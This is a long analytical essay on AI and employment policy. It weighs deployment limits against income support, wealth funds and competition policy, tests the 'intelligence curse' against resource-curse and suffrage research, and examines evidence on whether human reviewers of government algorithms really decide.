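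ITIF cites a federal survey of people who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66% were working again, as were 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before. These figures show that losing a job seldom shuts people out of work for good. But they come from an economy in which other employers still needed people, so they can't show what would happen if machines could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

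Restrictions can also protect people who already have a job at the expense of people who need their services. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction, a lawyer's advice costs $600, and only 10 of the tenants can pay. An AI service could give all 100 adequate advice for $20 each. A law that reserves legal advice for lawyers protects $6,000 of lawyers' income and leaves 90 tenants without help. The lawyers know what they would lose and will lobby to keep the law, but most of the tenants will never learn that an AI service could have helped them.

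Legislators are also bad at predicting which work people will do. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but demand for them has grown since. A legislature that believed him might have closed training places that hospitals turned out to need, or banned software that radiologists now find useful.

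Not all supporters of open deployment want a smaller welfare state. In an essay for the think tank American Compass, Atkinson accepts a higher minimum wage, a higher top rate of income tax and much better retraining, as long as the country also supports automation that replaces workers.

This is a strong case about living standards, but it barely addresses influence. A displaced electrician might earn his old wage in a job where nobody would notice if he went on strike. He would count as a success in the federal survey, even though someone who worries about human relevance would see his move as a loss.

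### How fast employers adopt AI

People can adjust more easily if AI spreads slowly. Atkinson (2023) told a US Senate forum that change would probably be gradual, and manageable if Congress improved its help for displaced workers. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument that change will be slow. Tawil explains that they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took more than forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it.

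Reliability is one reason for delay. If a system gets 99% of insurance claims right and nobody knows which 1% are wrong, a person may still have to check all of them. Companies also have to connect old databases, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy licensing rules. Improving a model's test scores doesn't make any of this much easier.

The claim that the models themselves will remain limited has held up less well. Tawil's April 2026 paper cites ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, as evidence that models reason poorly in general. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The case for slow change now depends more on how organizations behave than on what the models can do.

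The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* puts the share that did at 3.7% in September 2023, the earliest figure available. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Some of the increase since 2023 is due to the Census Bureau broadening its question. Firms answer only yes or no, so a dentist who drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. Most firms still answer no, which fits gradual change, though a few large employers could replace many workers without changing the share much.

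### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's data to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

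Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so there was no general collapse. But by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gap of 19%, because 89 workers for every original 100 is 19% fewer than 110. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

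The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rose in occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

If AI is responsible for this pattern, laws that protect existing staff, such as New York's LOADinG Act, do not help the people who are never hired. A 45-year-old official keeps her post, but a 23-year-old who would once have joined her office never gets an interview and has no job for the law to protect.

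But the study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. In a separate comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces this to 9.1 points. Also controlling for remote work and interest rates reduces it to 8.0, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. Education might be a rival explanation, or AI might particularly affect occupations with more graduates because it is good at what textbooks teach. Some differences between the occupations also began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the update, reports that the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys.

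One rival explanation is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. The New York Fed attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. That rise was small, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, and much of the later period came before most firms used AI. In an interview in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also favors this explanation, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. In the ADP data, however, allowing for remote work alone reduces the 17.9 points only to 15.2.

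In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to check whether unemployment among recent graduates jumped in the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. Reporter.gr gives the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 as 7.3% from June to August. In earlier summers since 2022, it averaged between 6.3% and 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Including graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one raises the rate by nearly two points, but there is still no significant increase.

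Both studies could be right. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager is missing from the exposed occupations in the ADP data, but she counts as employed in the household survey. Even at ADP's clients, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the loss. So far, a change in the kinds of jobs young people get fits the evidence better than a general shortage of jobs does. The graduate may still have lost income and bargaining power, which an unemployment rate can't measure.

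### Keeping influence without limiting AI

If machines eventually replace many workers, supporters of open deployment need another way for people to keep their influence. They have proposed several, which protect different aspects of human relevance.

**Income support** keeps people important as customers. A company has reason to care what someone wants if she has $20,000 a year to spend, whether or not she works. But a basic income does nothing to make employers need her. Wage insurance does a little more, because it tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the difference, someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would get an extra $10,000 a year. This gives her a reason to keep working, but only while there are jobs to take. Both policies also depend on the government continuing to pay, and whether a public that lives on such payments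 can defend them is a separate question.

**A public wealth fund** gives people a claim on the income machines produce. Alaska's fund, built from oil revenue, pays residents a yearly dividend, and state politicians decide how much. Norway's much larger fund doesn't pay individual dividends, but it votes at the shareholder meetings of thousands of companies it partly owns. A fund like Norway's gives the public formal authority over companies, though only through a parliament and the fund's managers. If such a fund owned a third of every AI company, the government would need the profits of companies it regulates, and might hesitate to impose any rule that reduced those profits.

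**Broad share ownership** would let people vote their own shares in AI companies. Suppose an AI company has 100 million shares, each paying $30 a year, and 300,000 citizens each have a stake of 100 shares. Nina's shares are held by a public fund that sends her $3,000 a year but keeps the votes. Omar owns his shares directly, so he gets 100 votes as well as the $3,000.

Omar will almost never cast the deciding vote, so on his own he has hardly more influence than Nina. But 300,000 people like Omar together hold 30% of the votes. If they organize and the other shareholders are divided, they can replace the directors. The same number of people like Nina can only ask politicians to give the fund different instructions.

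The company's rules can take that advantage away. Suppose the founders own 10 million of the company's 100 million shares, and their shares carry ten votes each, as founders' shares do at some technology companies. The founders have 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, while the citizens' 30% of the shares carries 16% of the votes. Omar still has formal authority, but he can't overrule the founders when they agree.

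Omar can also sell his shares, and people who need money will. When Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on selling would keep the votes spread out but stop Omar from cashing in his shares in an emergency. His interests as a shareholder may conflict with his interests as a citizen. If the company sells software to a benefits office, a cheaper and harsher system could raise his dividend, and he might vote for it as long as he doesn't need benefits himself.

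**Competition policy** protects people's ability to switch providers. A ministry that can choose among five AI suppliers is harder for any one supplier to dominate, and so is a patient whose records work with any hospital's system. Acemoglu and colleagues include antitrust enforcement in their program, but ITIF, which opposes deployment limits, also opposes stricter antitrust scrutiny of technology companies. Competition restrains the owners of AI systems, but it doesn't make workers more necessary, and by lowering the price of AI it gives employers more reason to replace them.

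The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that often sides with unions, would focus on power in the labor market. It thinks AI is unlikely to threaten wages directly and could raise living standards if workers had more bargaining power. Its *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Stronger unions would help workers use whatever leverage they have, but only while employers need their labor.

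**AI representatives** would use AI itself to strengthen people's influence, which none of the other proposals does. An assistant working for a benefit claimant could read the rules, notice that the office had ignored a medical letter, and write the appeal. It could also find 4,000 other claimants with the same complaint and help them write to their legislators. Assistants could make it much easier for such scattered people to organize.

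Assistants that argue on people's behalf help only if officials still listen. When the US telecommunications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. If everyone's assistant can write a convincing letter in seconds, a legislator learns little from receiving 4,000 of them. A ministry may also have a better assistant than the claimant, or the same company may supply both. A legal duty of loyalty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, would help with that conflict of interest. People would keep real influence only if their assistants argued for what they wanted, and a person who never reads the arguments may not notice if her assistant stops doing so.

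### Which forecast each policy assumes

Tawil sorts the debate about AI and work into three views, and most of the policies above make sense under only some of them.

| View | Forecast | Policies that fit | The cost if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | AI replaces a large part of white-collar labor within about ten years, and too few new jobs appear | Selective limits, large-scale redistribution, public funds | People wait longer for cheaper services, and taxes rise to solve a problem that never came |
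| Patient | AI displaces and assists workers over several decades | Better data, modest improvements to the safety net | Support is too small and arrives after people have lost their leverage |
| Excited | AI creates more work than it removes | Training, help with changing jobs, few barriers to new businesses | People train for jobs that machines then take |

The people Tawil calls excited disagree about how much the government has to do. Investors such as Marc Andreessen expect markets to create the jobs without help. The economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think the jobs could appear, but only if society encourages the right uses of AI and helps workers learn new skills.

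Atkinson's argument combines a forecast of slow change with optimism about jobs. It is weakest if change is fast, because spending may take years to create new work while an employer can install software in a month. Even slow transitions have been hard for workers. Tawil cites research showing that telephone operators displaced in the 1930s struggled to find new jobs, as did factory workers who lost theirs to Chinese competition.

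Since nobody knows which forecast is right, Tawil recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and short training courses, which would be useful under all of the forecasts. He also wants researchers to decide in advance which changes in the data should trigger stronger measures. A legislature could apply this approach to deployment by writing a limit now that takes effect only if, for example, employment in exposed occupations falls by a set amount. That would partly answer the objection that limits are based on wrong guesses about future work.

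Such a trigger would need an agreed definition of "exposed", which doesn't exist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI. The measures differed most on the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A trigger could also come too late, since firms that have hired no beginners for five years will have few experienced workers.

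On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and other experts signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI toward complementing people. The signatories include senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 16 Nobel laureates by Lichtenberg's count, or 15 according to HRD's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*.

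The statement proposes no laws and doesn't choose between deployment limits and the alternatives, which helps explain why people in all three of Tawil's camps supported it: Anton Korinek among the alarmed, Daron Acemoglu among the patient and Brynjolfsson among the excited. They agree that governments should prepare and that someone should steer the technology. A month later, ITIF rejected even that, arguing that countries that suppress labor-saving technology will lose investment and jobs to those that don't.

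## Does being needed give people power?

Suppose machines do nearly all the work and a government pays every adult $20,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. A finance minister wants to cut the payment to $12,000. If people's influence comes from elections, courts and a free press, they can vote the government out, just as they could when they had jobs. If their influence comes from the state needing their work and taxes, they have little leverage to stop the cut.

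People who trust institutions can therefore accept open deployment with generous income support, while those who think influence comes from being needed will want to keep people in paid work, public office and the army, even if that has drawbacks.

Alaska is a small test of whether being needed gives people power. In 2016 its governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, cutting it to $1,022 per person, because low oil prices had caused a budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised much larger dividends, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would have given them. Even though these voters had jobs, they could punish politicians for the cut but could not undo it.

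### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people will do badly if nobody needs them. They think powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state that relies on income tax builds schools and roads because productive citizens pay more tax. A technology company gives its programmers free meals because a rival might hire them.

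If AI systems did the work, states would get their money from the companies that own the systems and would gain nothing by training people for jobs. Drago and Laine argue that parents' desire for human teachers won't keep schools open if the government has no reason to fund them and parents have no wages to pay the fees.

The name "intelligence curse" refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of many states that live on oil or mineral revenue to stay poor or badly governed. Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their revenue to tell whether AI is having the same effect. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a shift toward the Norwegian or Saudi pattern as a sign that the intelligence curse had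 begun.

But rentier states vary widely in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

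Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a credible threat of revolt and spent oil money on public services to win people over. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would sway a government with advanced AI, because it could spot a rebellion early and put it down with drones.

The Gulf states also show that the people an economy needs most aren't always the ones treated best. Foreigners make up close to nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the private-sector work. Both economies depend on them, yet they can't vote, and the authorities can deport anyone who organizes a strike. Citizens do much less of the work and live far better, many of them in comfortable state jobs, but they have little say over the government. The citizens' position is close to the relative disempowerment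 that people fear from AI, and it has lasted for decades.

### What oil does to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the political half of the resource curse on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its dependence on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then estimated how strongly oil exports predicted the score five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been before.

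A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, scored 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports didn't. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them before the state can tax it.

Oil did more damage in poor countries. Ross applied his model to a hypothetical country of 20 million people that finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. The model predicts that the country would lose 0.93 points within five years if its income was $800 per person before the discovery, and 0.16 points if its income was $8,000.

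Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. This is a serious weakness, because Kuwait differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences could explain why one is a monarchy and the other a democracy.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data for up to 163 countries, going back to 1800, to test whether countries became less democratic as their own oil income rose. They found that on average they didn't, and in their main estimate higher oil income went with more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that depended on natural resources individually. Only eight had a history that looked like a resource curse, while in 19 democracy and resource income tended to rise together.

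Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the late 1970s. As late as 1949, just four countries produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year, and foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalized their oil industries. By one estimate they cite, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil harms democracy by making the state rich, the harm should appear only after nationalization. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

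Andersen and Ross also criticize the country-by-country histories. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so faster, so the oil states' progress is not evidence against a curse.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the curse starts in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. They think such averages understate the harm, because other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies. That would strengthen their case about oil but weaken the analogy with AI, because the intelligence curse is supposed to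 threaten established democracies too.

If oil money frees governments from depending on their citizens, losing it should restore that dependence. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these producers. For countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points. Where data exist, government revenue had fallen by about 10 percentage points of GDP within a decade, while protests and electoral competition had increased.

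This is good evidence that oil money affects politics, though the reason is less clear. A government that runs short of money may need its taxpayers more, or may have less to spend on soldiers and bribes. Only the first explanation depends on the government needing people. Even after the decline, the oil producers remained much less democratic than other countries.

Some political scientists doubt that there is a general resource curse. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that it is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Several of these are tiny states that may have survived as separate countries partly because of oil, so treating them as typical exaggerates oil's effect elsewhere. After correcting for this, they find no curse, and they note that Latin America's oil producers became democratic. In a similar test in 2001, Ross found that allowing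 for the peninsula's special character reduced his estimate of oil's effect by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

Together, the studies make it likely that oil money has helped some autocrats stay in power since governments began to collect most of it. They don't show that a state will neglect its people whenever it can do without their taxes.

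### Norway, and institutions that came before the oil

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It had an honest civil service, reliable courts and a press that watched both. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. They regard Norway as proof that good government can break the curse, but they doubt many countries could copy it.

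The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl has also pointed out that Norway was wealthy before it found oil, so its government felt no strong need for a new source of revenue. It is impossible to tell from one country how much was due to money and how much to institutions. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil boom. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their matches, but countries that had been highly democratic beforehand did not.

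Brazil provides a cleaner comparison, because its municipalities share a national government and laws. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) covers about 950 of them. A fixed formula based on population, oil prices and coastal geography determines how much each receives from offshore oil, so mayors can't affect the amount. The money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. Mayors in those places hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

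Strong institutions may not always have to come before oil wealth. Timor-Leste became a stable democracy while depending heavily on oil, without Norway's wealth or its long experience of self-government. Guyana began producing oil only in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics haven't changed in the way the resource curse predicts, though a few years is a short test.

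However, none of these countries stopped needing its people. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, so it still depends on taxing the rest of the economy, and it needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and defend the country. Its history shows that a democracy can receive a huge unearned income and stay democratic while its citizens keep working, but not whether it would stay democratic if they all stopped.

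### How people won the vote

The history of voting rights is another test of where political power comes from. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. A king facing an angry crowd can promise cheaper bread, but he can break the promise once the crowd goes home. Giving people the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can later use their votes to defend what they gained.

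Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested this on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. In 1830 and 1831, farm laborers across southern England burned barns and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that reformers did better in the 1831 election in constituencies with more riots nearby.

The rioters were angry partly because threshing machines were taking their winter work. Farmers needed the laborers less, so the laborers' influence came from the damage they could do. This is encouraging for anyone who expects machines to replace workers, but the 1832 act mainly enfranchised middle-class men, and most farm laborers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. Modern police could also stop a barn-burner far more easily, and automated police might not need the cooperation of officers who sympathized with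 him.

Governments have also given the vote to people they needed as soldiers. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, which almost tripled the electorate. Servicemen could vote at 19, while many conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when many of the men it drafted to fight in Vietnam were still too young to vote.

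Women's suffrage fits this pattern less well. Many of the women who made shells in British factories during the First World War were under 30, and they had to wait until 1928 to vote. Women in New Zealand could vote in 1893, without a war. The political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians tended to support votes for women when they expected this to help them in a competitive election. If she is right, women's suffrage depended on parties already competing for votes.

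The evidence on taxes is also mixed. As Ross recounts, historians trace demands for representation in early modern England and France to kings who wanted to raise taxes. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign of this in the Middle East, where heavy taxes led to revolts but not to democracy.

People have also lost the vote while their work was still needed. Landowners in the American South depended on Black workers throughout the late 19th century, but in 1898 Louisiana adopted a constitution that used literacy and property tests to stop Black men from voting. About 130,000 Black men were registered to vote there in 1896, and about 1,300 in 1904. The federal government had stopped enforcing their rights.

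However, people can keep the vote after the need that helped them win it has gone. Britain stopped calling up young men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away their vote. This supports the view that rights can survive on their own once established, although both countries still needed young people as workers.

### People who are protected without being needed

Rich countries already support many people whose work they don't need. Children, retired people and many disabled people receive schooling, pensions and care that cost far more than the tax they currently pay. Pensions in particular suggest that governments don't look after only the people who are useful to them.

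A government that cared only about future revenue would spend on children before retired people, since children will one day pay taxes. The American record looks more like the opposite. By the official measure, poverty among Americans aged 65 and over fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in 2023, while child poverty fell only from 27% to 15%. Since older people vote and children can't, this fits an explanation based on votes better than one based on the government's need for future taxpayers. The comparison is imperfect, because children are usually poor when their parents earn little, and many people regard a pension as something they have paid for.

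Disabled Americans have won rights without being able to threaten a strike. In April 1977, more than 100 disabled protesters and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination. They had a sympathetic press, the freedom to protest, and allies with jobs and money who brought food and paid for travel.

Relatives and other allies may matter most when institutions fail. Between January 1940 and August 1941, Nazi Germany killed about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, describing them as a burden on the nation. Elections and courts did not protect them. Hitler halted the gassings after relatives and church leaders objected, probably because he needed public support for the war, including theirs. But doctors continued the killing in hospitals by other means.

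Most people who don't work today have a parent, child or friend who does. Workers also have selfish reasons to back pensions, because they expect to retire and would otherwise have to support their parents. If AI replaced a tenth of the workforce, the remaining workers could still defend the unemployed. But few people would have a relative whose work was needed if AI replaced almost everyone, and people would then have to rely on the vote, the law and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

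Foreign aid is a rough measure of how much people give out of goodwill alone. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income to people abroad, most of whom neither work for them nor vote in their elections. They spend about a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programs at home. Political power can't explain the whole gap, because people feel closer to their compatriots than to strangers, but relying on charity would still be risky.

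### Where the likeness to oil fails

The oil studies could understate the danger from AI in two ways. First, a ruler with oil income can do without taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse his orders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could replace all three. Second, AI won't run out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop its people's skills because demand for its oil may fall, but Drago and Laine expect a state that lives on AI income to have much less reason to do so.

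In other respects they could overstate it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that foreign companies paid governments for access to their oil, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource to each country. A small country that rents its AI from a foreign supplier might therefore resemble an oil producer before nationalization. Most of the profit went abroad in that period, and Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of a curse during it. The country's workers could still lose their bargaining power, but its government wouldn't gain a large new income that let it ignore them. Competition between suppliers could also lower the price of AI and spread the gains across thousands of ordinary businesses, leaving no single source of income for a ruler to seize.

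The best test would be to follow established democracies as the share of their revenue from taxes on wages falls. If the countries where it fell furthest then restricted protest, ignored election results or cut care for retired people more than similar countries did, that would be strong evidence for the intelligence curse. If they kept their services and freedoms for a decade or two, even with few people in work, that would count heavily against the intelligence curse. Cuts to schools would be harder to interpret, since a country might spend less on job training simply because there were fewer jobs to train for. A comparison group is essential, as the dispute over Haber and Menaldo's country histories shows.

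Waiting for that evidence is risky. The effects of declining oil took years to build up, and people might lose much of their leverage before the effects of AI are clear. *Position* concludes that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money for itself, so passing it early protects people only if they can still defend it once the state no longer needs them.

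## Do human reviewers really decide?

If people can't count on their work being needed, laws that leave the final decision to a person matter more, because they give people authority that doesn't depend on that need. But this authority protects claimants and defendants only if reviewers use it well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that rely on human oversight and concluded that most of the evidence is against such policies.

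Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. They all assume that a person who can overrule an algorithm will catch its mistakes. None requires an agency to test officials and the algorithm together before using it.

Green also thinks the promise of human review lets agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to defend. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, because judges could always disregard its score. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and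 one that does needs a better safeguard than the discretion of the judges it influences.

He would make agencies show that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. They would test the oversight first with ordinary people in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use the algorithm, and afterward keep tracking when officials override it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

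When the evidence is missing, Green would mostly leave the decision to people without an algorithm. But people make mistakes too, so this default could also do harm. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection with a sample of 4,681, researchers randomly chose the reported families for which workers could consult an algorithm before deciding whether to investigate. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital stays for injuries, although the workers investigated no more families overall. This is the kind of evidence Green asks for, but the experiment compared these workers with workers who had no algorithm, so it doesn't show whether they improved on the algorithm's own advice.

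### How often officials overrule the system

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting score helps determine what protection she gets. They can change the score but accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). An audit by the organization Eticas reported the same figure. Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on only 31 interviews, elDiario.es reports, but the officials' figure doesn't depend on it.

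Some of the scores were badly wrong. About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, later reported more harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received one of those two ratings. These deaths don't show how many of the mistakes an officer could have recognized at the time.

Catalan prisons use a program called RisCanvi to help decide on parole and temporary release. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, even though just 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the rate of agreement was 95% or more (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

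These two figures don't establish that officials approve bad predictions without thinking, because an official who understands what the program's flags mean would have the same override rate as one who misunderstands them. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 inmates will reoffend. At the error rates in a 2014 official report, RisCanvi would flag 85 of those 110 as medium or high risk, along with 383 of the 890 who won't reoffend. Only 18% of the flagged inmates would reoffend, but fewer than 5% of the others would. An official would therefore be right to accept a flag as meaning "riskier than most," but badly mistaken to take it as "will probably reoffend." She may well make that mistake, because the program doesn't show her the 18% figure.

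Other things can lower the rate. Prison staff assess the risk factors that go into RisCanvi, so their judgment influences the result before anyone reviews it. Caseworkers may also ration their disagreements. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models overrides as a limited budget, and under such a limit a caseworker might let one doubtful score stand so that she can overrule a worse one later.

A high override rate doesn't prove good judgment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed 70% of an algorithm's recommendations about defendants awaiting trial. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrule recommendations to release people, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But *Man and machine* also reports a study in which some judges did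 better than the algorithm.

Which recommendations an official rejects matters more than how many. Suppose a system gets 5 of every 100 claims wrong, and two caseworkers each review 100 claims and overrule it 5 times. If the first overrules exactly the wrong decisions, all 100 claims end up right. If the second picks at random, she will usually reverse five correct decisions and fix none of the wrong ones. Some European regulators treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but that test would give the same result for both caseworkers, since each agrees with the system 95% of the time.

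### Planting errors on purpose

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show more clearly than override rates whether human reviewers really decide. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

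| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions in this study were wrong much more often than anyone would accept from a working product, and the radiologists weren't treating real patients. Still, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestions were wrong.

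Giving people answers may make this worse over time. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. According to Spatola's later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), people who got direct answers tended to rely on the system more and more. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article doesn't include the size of the effect. If the effect holds for casework, a benefits office's reviews might be at their worst after the system has worked well for months.

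The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they thought well of AI. Asking caseworkers for a written explanation only when they disagree with the system adds this kind of work.

The bias can also be much weaker than in the mammogram study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. However, the cadets were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

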